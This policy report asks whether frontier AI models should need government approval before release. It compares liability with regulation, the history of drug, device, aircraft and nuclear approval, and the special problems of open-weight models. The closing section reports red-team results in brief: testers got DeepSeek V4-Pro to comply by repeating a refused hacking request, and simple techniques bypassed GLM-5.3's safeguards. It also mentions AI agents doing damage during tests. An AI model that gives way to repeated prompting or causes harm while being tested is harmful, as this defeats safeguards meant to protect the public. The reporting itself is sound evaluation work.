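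Even a perfect monitor detects a failure only as it happens. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, that may be early enough to block an answer or suspend an account. Monitoring does not help with copies of an open-weight model that run elsewhere.

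## When is checking beforehand better than liability afterwards?

An imperfect check can still be worth requiring if it prevents more harm than its delays and false alarms cause. The main alternative, relying on liability alone, works well for ordinary software, whose mistakes are usually small and easy to trace. It works much less well for a model that could do more damage than its developer could pay for.

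### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The table applies these four factors to a program that sorts a shop's invoices and to Heron, the imaginary frontier model.

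| Condition | Invoice program | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The vendor | The developer knows the model best, but security agencies may know more about the threats |
| Could the company pay? | Yes, since a lost invoice costs little | Not for a catastrophe |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Probably not, since the customer can see the mistake and knows who sold the program | Quite possibly, if the harm is hard to trace |
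| What does each system cost to run? | Checking thousands of such programs would cost more than a few lawsuits | Reviewing a few dozen models a year is cheap compared with the possible harm |

All four conditions favour liability for the invoice program. They conflict for Heron, because the developer knows the model best but might not have to pay for the damage.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumed that a regulator cannot observe each company's circumstances and has to set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can match its precautions to its own risks. Prior approval partly avoids this problem because the authority examines evidence about each model.

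But a company will also match its precautions to what it expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm. In Shavell's model, it treats an accident as costing

*q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *h* is the harm, *y* is the company's assets and *q* is the chance that someone sues. Suppose Heron causes $1 trillion of damage, its developer has assets of $200 billion, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit, which the victims would win. The developer would then expect to pay 0.5 × $200 billion = $100 billion, a tenth of the harm, and would have too little reason to prevent it.

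Victims may struggle to win such a case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), arguing for a strict liability bill, points out that they cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. But victims would still have to show that Heron caused the harm, and the developer would have no more money to pay them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they join a private oversight scheme. The private overseers would then have to prevent misuse with little help from the courts.

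Liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, because a worrying test result may later be used as evidence against the company. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone inadequate for frontier AI, and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

In Shavell's model, using both regulation and liability is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need on its own, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier companies do more than the minimum. Liability adds nothing only when companies are so unlikely to pay damages that none would exceed the standard. The economists Chen and Hua similarly find that, for AI, a well-designed liability rule can deal with ordinary failures but regulation can do better against extreme risks. For Heron, this would mean checking for catastrophic dangers before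 release and leaving matters such as bad financial advice to lawsuits.

Courts also make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that this unpredictability discourages useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can encourage it by reducing the risk. In some situations they would exempt a company that meets the standard from liability. That would be a bad idea for frontier models, because the developer would have less reason to look for faults that the official tests missed.

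### A break-even test

Prior approval is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *D* + *C*

The left side is the expected harm that the check prevents. *p* is the chance that a model is seriously harmful, *s* is the share of harmful models that the check stops, and *H* is the harm one of them would do. On the right, *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe models that the authority blocks, and *B* is the benefit lost each time it blocks one. *D* is the loss from delaying a model, and *C* is the cost of reviewing it.

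Take some invented figures: *p* = 1 per cent, *H* = $100 billion, *f* = 5 per cent, *B* = $2 billion, *D* = $300 million and *C* = $10 million. The costs are

0.99 × 0.05 × $2 billion + $300 million + $10 million = $409 million

Without a check, the expected harm is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The check therefore has to stop about 41 per cent of harmful models to break even. Nobody has measured what share of harmful frontier models a check would stop.

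The next table changes only *p* and *H*.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Harm if it is | Expected harm | Share the check must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 41% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | 4% |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | Impossible to break even |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | Impossible to break even |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 4% |
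| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 41% |

The answer depends mainly on *p* multiplied by *H*. Two people who agree about how good the tests are can still disagree completely about prior approval if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times less likely than the other does. The formula is also easy to abuse, because a large enough *H* will justify almost any check even when *p* is tiny. Guesses about *p* therefore need as much scrutiny as the tests do.

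Delay accounts for most of the cost in this example. Halving it would reduce the required share from 41 to 26 per cent, while raising the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent would increase the required share to 71 per cent. A stricter authority may stop more dangerous models and still do worse overall if it also blocks many safe ones. Spending more on testers is less of a worry, since an extra $90 million per model would pay for itself if it raised the share of harmful models stopped by more than nine percentage points.

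The value of *p* should be the risk that remains after developers have responded to the threat of liability. If fear of lawsuits leads them to fix or abandon half of their harmful models, *p* falls to 0.5 per cent and the check has to stop 82 per cent of the harmful models that remain. Developers will probably have dealt with the most obvious faults, so *s* may fall as well. If the check applies only at release, *H* should also exclude harm during training and internal use.

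### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A company can release a wrongly delayed model later, but it may be unable to undo the damage from a wrongly released one. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when releasing the model now looks like a good bet. In the worked example, releasing a model without a check has an expected value of

0.99 × $2 billion − 0.01 × $100 billion = $980 million

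If a delay costing $300 million revealed for certain whether the model was harmful, the developer could release the model only if it was safe. The expected value would rise to 0.99 × $2 billion − $300 million = $1.68 billion. A waiting period is worth imposing only if somebody will use it to learn about the model, because otherwise it just loses $300 million. Waiting would be worth less if the developer could withdraw the model before it did much harm.

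In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the more powerful the technology has become, the greater the damage. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where the possible damage is smallest.

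In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't stop using it. The damage in each industry is one to five times its output. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a future disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

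In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, the model discounts future output at 4 per cent a year, barely more than the 3.8 per cent growth rate. Benefits in the distant future therefore count for almost as much as benefits now, and a few years' delay loses little of the total. The delay might matter more to some people, such as patients waiting for a new medicine.

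These results change with the assumptions. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. If rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption can again be best. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about the harm by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if the adoption is reversible. The 40 and 60 years depend on assumed figures and are not forecasts. One such figure is the 20 per cent chance of disaster, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

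The model supports risk-based rules more directly than prior approval of individual neural networks. In it, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong industries, such as social media, if disinformation is profitable for the companies but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing which industries adopt first. A temporary ban in the most dangerous industries could change that, and in the basic version of the model, some ban of this kind is always better than no rules.

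### When the developer is too optimistic

Liability can fail even if a company is rich enough to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a model would bring its developer $2 billion, and the developer expects it to cause $1 billion of harm while the regulator expects $3 billion. The developer will release the model even if it is fully liable, because it expects to come out $1 billion ahead.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that can sell a product in two periods and tends to be more optimistic about its harm than the rest of society. A limited release in the first period may reveal how harmful the product is, and the developer can still withdraw it in the second. In the model, full liability produces the best outcome if everyone has the same beliefs and the developer can pay, but not if the developer is too optimistic or the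 law limits what it has to pay.

Charging companies for expected harm in advance would help when they could not afford to pay for an accident afterwards. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm with assets of $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of pollution. The firm could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on AI would also have to depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is.

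One proposal is for the regulator to approve products in two stages. The regulator allows a full release if the risk looks low enough, and otherwise limits the product to a set number of users. It then uses the results of the limited release to decide whether to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the model behind this proposal, two-stage approval produces the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

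If the first release is irreversible, for instance because the first users can copy the model's weights, a limited trial loses its purpose. The regulator then has to weigh the expected benefits against the expected harm and either allow or forbid the release. A bigger limitation is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too fearful, the policy will block useful products and still count as ideal in their analysis. In the 2023 version of the paper, they found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The result is a good argument for staged release when developers are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they are.

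### Does competition make developers release too early?

Supporters of prior approval argue that competition makes even careful developers hurry. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. A company that skips the tests while its rival completes them takes $500 million of business from the rival but adds $200 million to its expected damages, for a net gain of $300 million. If the rival skips the tests, the company loses $500 million by completing them, but only the $200 million in damages by skipping them too. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both completed them. A rule that made both companies wait would solve the problem.

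The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives an example of the harm caused by companies racing each other. Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car because they worried it would make the car seem overly cautious beside its competitors. In 2018 the car killed a pedestrian. The centre also blames racing for the Bhopal gas disaster, but doesn't explain the connection.

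Opponents reply that liability can remove the reward for hurrying. In the example, if skipping the tests added $600 million to a company's expected damages instead of $200 million, both companies would finish testing. Competition alone therefore does not justify prior approval. The case for it also depends on companies not paying for all the harm they cause, which is likely in a catastrophe.

Concern for their reputation also gives companies a reason to hold back risky models. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 without a government order, and in September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests. Customers can punish a company for visible failures, but they may never learn about a danger that has not yet caused harm. A disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part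 of that loss.

Insurers could restrain developers by charging higher premiums for riskier models. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that even large firms may be unable to pay for a disaster, and that such firms have little reason to insure against damages they would never pay. The law would therefore have to require insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but can make them less careful if insurers can't. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that some major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

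Other proposals would spread the cost of a disaster more widely. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose money if a specified disaster happens, so they have a reason to demand better terms from a reckless laboratory. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, which would encourage them to monitor one another. Both proposals would make more money available for compensation, but the damage from a large enough catastrophe could still exceed it.

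Compulsory insurance would also bring back a check before release. If Heron's developer needed a policy before launching the model, the insurer would have to examine Heron and could refuse to cover it. The developer would still need permission, but from a private company with its own money at stake instead of a public authority.

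## What has prior approval of drugs, medical devices and aircraft achieved and cost?

The United States has required approval of new aircraft designs since the 1920s and of new drugs since 1938, so these rules have a long track record. They have kept some very harmful products off the market and delayed some useful ones. The best evidence suggests that approval is most valuable for new and dangerous products, and least valuable for products whose failures are well understood.

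### From a poisonous medicine to staged trials

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for throat infections. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

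That law allowed Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, to keep thalidomide off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. But companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use, with almost no supervision. Seidman records in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had babies with deformities.

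In 1962 Congress closed this gap and went further. Companies now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. Drugs were no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond.

Drug testing today starts in the laboratory and on animals. Phase 1 trials then check for side effects and a safe dose in perhaps 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in as many as 3,000. More people take the drug only after the earlier results justify it, and the FDA can stop the trials at any point.

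The FDA came to demand far more evidence. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Did the 1962 law stop useful drugs?

The number of new chemical drugs introduced in the United States fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 drug law. In the model, companies introduce more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and fewer when many drugs are already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law.

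Peltzman then estimated the loss to patients from how much they had been willing to pay for new drugs above the price. Each year's new drugs had provided $51.9 million of this benefit annually before the law, and $9.9 million afterwards. Losing the $42 million difference every year, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, is equivalent to losing

$42 million ÷ 0.10 = $420 million

at once. The law also saved patients money on useless drugs, but much less than this. Peltzman put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. The estimate did not include any benefit from safer drugs.

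The weakness of this method is that it treats everything the model can't explain as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Researchers might already have made the easier discoveries, the thalidomide disaster might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have led to more testing anyway.

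To separate the law's effect from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects the other causes, the American law roughly halved research productivity. A fuller statistical analysis similarly found that the law had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. The true effect may be larger, because Britain also tightened its rules and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law greatly reduced innovation, but wrong to blame it for the entire fall.

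How much patients lost depends on whether the missing drugs were any good. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman cited expert ratings suggesting that fewer than 10 per cent of new chemical drugs had been ineffective even before 1962. But by 1984 the FDA, reviewing products it had approved under the old law, had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many of these were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate left out. The requirement to prove effectiveness may therefore have saved patients more than that estimate suggests.

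At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in America. Peltzman declined because the argument also concerned drugs that companies had never developed, but he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. A few years later, practolol's maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged patients' eyes. The critics still had a point about heart drugs, since according to Seidman the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972, when a single official who distrusted drug companies could block them. In 1974 the FDA retracted its earlier claims that American patients were missing nothing.

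### Faster reviews and different standards

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the resulting faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. By their estimate, earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

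A single painkiller could reverse that conclusion. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of these were fatal and each death cost 16 years of life, the loss was

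88,000 × 0.44 × 16 ≈ 620,000 years of life

or twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews had saved. Some FDA officials disputed Graham's figures, and a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. But one wrong decision about a very popular product can clearly outweigh years of good ones. Vioxx also stayed on sale for five years, so the monitoring after approval failed as well.

The FDA normally requires a drug trial to meet a threshold that a useless drug would pass by luck only 2.5 per cent of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated a separate threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used data on how badly each disease affects Americans to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works.

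For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best threshold was about 24 to 28 per cent, roughly ten times laxer than the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than usual. In a working paper of the same name, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also found the usual threshold too strict for cirrhosis of the liver, for which the best was 16.6 per cent.

A lax threshold lets through more useless drugs, which is a drawback even for dying patients. Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and 20 of them work. With trials of the usual size, a 2.5 per cent threshold would approve about 16 of the effective drugs and two useless ones. At 25 per cent, nearly all 20 effective drugs would pass, along with 20 useless ones, and doctors would have to work out which ones worked. This may be a good trade-off for a patient with months to live, but it would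 be a poor one for someone with a mild illness.

The FDA has since become more open to Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the chance that a drug works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) describes the new guidance on these methods.

### Medical devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. For most Class I devices, which are low-risk, a company only has to register its facility. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and a Class III device normally needs clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, FDA-related expenses for bringing a device to market averaged $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

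In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into a lower regulatory class. Rogers compared them with similar devices whose class did not change, and found no sign that the two groups had followed different trends before the move.

| Change | Innovation and competition | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses | Patents and new devices rose by 140 to 315% | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen |
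| Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing | Patents rose modestly, and prices of related procedures fell by 32% | Reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71% |

The price result is less certain than it looks, because the fall in prices was less than half as large when human coders, instead of an AI model, matched devices to medical procedures. The first row of the table is based on only 12 types of device, so a moderate increase in injuries could have gone undetected.

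Devices became safer after a safety check was removed, which Rogers attributes to liability. FDA clearance had given companies a defence in court, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies, which had more to lose in a lawsuit. It did not improve after a similar change in 2015, when the companies involved had no such defence to lose. This supports keeping developers liable after approval, as does the economic theory of regulation.

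The FDA chose to relax the rules for devices it considered relatively safe, so the results don't show what would happen if it stopped checking new heart valves. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to II increased the share of serious incidents only if the technology was less than about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to I, the cutoff was about 63 years. These ages are rough, but they fit the idea that early checks teach regulators and companies how a product fails.

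In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies check riskier medical devices, and they have traditionally asked for less evidence than US regulators. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the two systems in 2020, using data on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They found that Europeans got new stents earlier, but that US requirements were close to the best balance between access and risk, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. The study covers one type of device, and the EU has since tightened its rules.

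### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and issues a production certificate that allows the manufacturer to build copies. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people. Certification is not the only reason for the low number of deaths from 2010 to 2024, because pilot training, air traffic control and the investigation of every serious accident also prevent crashes.

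The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but they work for the company that wants the certificate.

The weaknesses of this arrangement contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered it. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. A House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about safety concerns but had not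 passed them on.

Boeing had certified the MAX as a modification of the 737, a design from the 1960s, so it received less scrutiny than a new aircraft would have. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

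AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate. They can reasonably leave routine tests to the company, but outsiders should repeat any test where a mistake could lead to catastrophe, especially after a change like Boeing's to MCAS.

### Did licensing stop nuclear power?

Critics of prior approval often point to American nuclear power. Utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, and critics blame a regulator that kept adding requirements, sometimes for plants already under construction. Each change could require tearing out finished work while interest on the loans accumulated.

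Others put more weight on economics. Utilities had started cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and interest rates were high. South Korea also licensed its reactors, but it built similar designs repeatedly and reduced their cost. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were licensed in 2012 and began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Much of that delay came from problems with construction and contractors after licensing. Licensing probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, but it is hard to say whether they would have been competitive without it. For AI, the clearest warning is against changing the rules halfway through an expensive project, such as a long training run.

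### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Many proposals for AI licensing are based on the FDA, but a frontier model has little in common with a drug. The table includes Heron, the imaginary frontier model.

| | New drug | New aircraft | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A named disease | Flight within set limits | Almost any task that involves a computer |
| Main measure | A health outcome, such as survival after a year | Specified requirements for structure, engines and controls | Many test scores, with no agreed overall measure |
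| Stability | A fixed formula | A fixed design | Frequent updates, new tools and changes by customers |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly the patient | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Possibly millions of people who never use it |

"An FDA for AI?" (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, concludes that a simple copy of drug approval would be a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

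One reason is that the product is hard to define. An authority could approve Heron's weights, the chatbot built on them, or an agent that uses the chatbot to run a company's computers, and each would pose different dangers. Many firms also share the work, so the developer may not know what its customers have built. Drug companies face only a small version of this problem, when doctors prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

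Carpenter and Ezell also stress that AI's risks are deeply uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how often patients suffer liver damage because doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Nobody can yet list all the ways Heron might cause harm or estimate how likely each one is. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that an AI system that works well under controlled conditions may fail in real use. Drugs sometimes do too, but human bodies vary much less than the uses of a general-purpose model.

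Finally, harm from AI can spread to people who never agreed to the risk. This makes testing harder, since a trial on 3,000 users would not detect an attack that one of them later carried out on strangers. It also strengthens the case for public control, because while a patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to risk taking an unproven drug, Heron's customers can't accept the risk of an epidemic on everyone else's behalf.

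Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, but they recommend first learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving the tests. The aircraft-style procedure in *Certified Safe* would avoid some of these problems because the authority and the developer would agree on requirements for each model. This suits a complicated machine better than one large trial would. But aviation engineers can base their requirements on well-understood physics and a century of accident reports, and AI has no equivalent yet.

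*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme for AI would be more flexible than earlier ones. Congress could write a flexible law, but the growth of drug applications from 27 pages to 72,000 suggests that an agency's demands can still expand greatly.

The newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, since a single model has so many uses. It also notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months. The FDA's usual review of six to ten months would take up at least 40 per cent of such a model's life. Most proposals for AI involve much shorter reviews. A review of 30 to 90 days would take up between 7 and 30 per cent, and customers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

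The requirement to prove effectiveness also suits AI poorly. Patients often can't tell whether a drug has helped them, but a company soon notices if a model writes bad software. An AI authority could therefore examine only safety and let customers judge usefulness. That would be closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one, and the 1938 law was in force during the productive years that Peltzman used as a baseline. The fall in new drugs after 1962 is therefore poor evidence against a short safety review, though it is better evidence against a review with no deadline and an ever-longer list of required tests.

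The control of experiments applies better to AI. Thalidomide harmed Americans while it was still experimental, much as AI agents did damage during tests in 2026. The 1962 rule that a company needs permission before it tests a drug on people is a useful precedent for checking AI test environments in advance.

Drug and aircraft regulators treat major changes more strictly than minor ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in the EU and UK a drug company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, but needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. This distinction would be harder to apply to AI, because no single measurement can show that a retrained model is equivalent to the old one, whereas a maker of generic drugs can measure whether its pill delivers the same dose as the original.

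The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits established processes like the FDA's with making technical decisions about specific risks. By contrast, American officials who review AI models do not currently have to give public reasons for their decisions or allow appeals. An AI law could require both without making reviews as long as drug trials.

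## Would prior approval favour large firms, and can it reach open-weight and foreign models?

Prior approval would probably favour large firms somewhat, mainly because they can more easily withstand the wait for a decision. If approval were required only above a high compute threshold, almost no small company would have to apply. Open-weight models from abroad are a harder problem, because a foreign company can publish a comparable model a few months after an American one appears, and no authority can recall the copies.

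### What an application would cost

The cost of an application depends little on the size of the applicant. Public figures for a frontier developer's testing are scarce, but the computing seems cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a cost of about $85 per attempt at a simulated attack on a company network for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. AISI gives each model ten attempts, so the exercise costs about $850 per model. A thousand such exercises would cost $850,000, or about 0.3 per cent of a $300 million training budget.

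Expert test designers and laboratory trials cost much more. But even a $10 million review, as assumed in the earlier break-even example, would add only about 3 per cent to that budget. The same review would cost 50 times the budget of a firm that spends $200,000 adapting an existing model. That firm would use far too little computation to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have to pay for a review unless the law also covered risky modifications.

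The threshold doesn't help a new frontier developer, and waiting for approval may cost such a company more than the review itself. If it spends $2 million a day on staff and chips and has nothing else to sell, a 90-day wait costs it $180 million. An established laboratory loses sales too, but it keeps earning money from the models it has already released. A firm deadline would therefore help newcomers more than a discount on the fee would.

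Newcomers also need to know the rules. More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had shown the framework only to selected companies, leaving smaller and open-source developers mostly to guess what it contained. A published licensing law would remove that advantage, but it could create another if large companies helped to write the tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an AI regulator in which companies would have a large say.

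Prior approval would affect firms that build on other companies' models by changing the prices they pay and the models they can choose from. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A law that kept such cheap models off the market could hurt a small software company even if it never had to apply for approval itself. But the company could also rely on the authority's tests of an approved model, since it could not afford to repeat those tests.

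### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing

The best-known argument that licensing would fail is *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023). They first argue that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training gets cheaper, the runs get smaller and the surveillance has to become more intrusive. They say a compute threshold would provide "a few years of time" at most before too many people could afford to train a dangerous model.

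Their main evidence is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, so the cost halved about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million today would cost $50 million in a little over four years and $1 million in eleven or twelve. They also cite Falcon, a leading open model of 2023, which was trained on 384 chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, or $0.8 million to $2.3 million at the rental prices they give.

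They also argue that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of products used the same model, one security flaw would affect them all, and a job applicant the model marked down could be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders, which would give the companies more influence over the next set of rules.

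The claim that prior approval would favour large firms conflicts with the claim that it can't reach open-weight and foreign models. If nobody can enforce a licence, it won't reduce the market to a handful of companies. Both claims could still be partly true if honest firms gave up while lawbreakers carried on, but a frontier training run is hard to hide, and the companies behind the leading open models release them under their own names.

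Kapoor and Narayanan were right that abilities would spread, and the abilities spread faster than "a few years" suggests. They expected cheap training to create too many developers to police, but instead a few large companies trained expensive models and gave the weights away. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). A government could supervise a company like that fairly easily if it were in the government's own country.

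Old abilities have become cheap to reproduce, but a new frontier model is still too expensive for all but a few companies. An authority can therefore check each new frontier model before its release, but it can't expect to keep that model's abilities scarce for long. The price of computing has already concentrated the market without any licensing law, so a licence would at worst add to that concentration.

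### Why open weights are the hard case

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place. The safeguards are often already weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request until it complied.

More recent models are no better protected. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published these results. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI had already found much the same with the previous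 version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks.

An authority reviewing an open-weight release would have one chance to decide correctly, and could not rely on safeguards that users can remove. It would therefore need a stricter standard than for a closed model, and some models would pass only if their developers kept the weights private.

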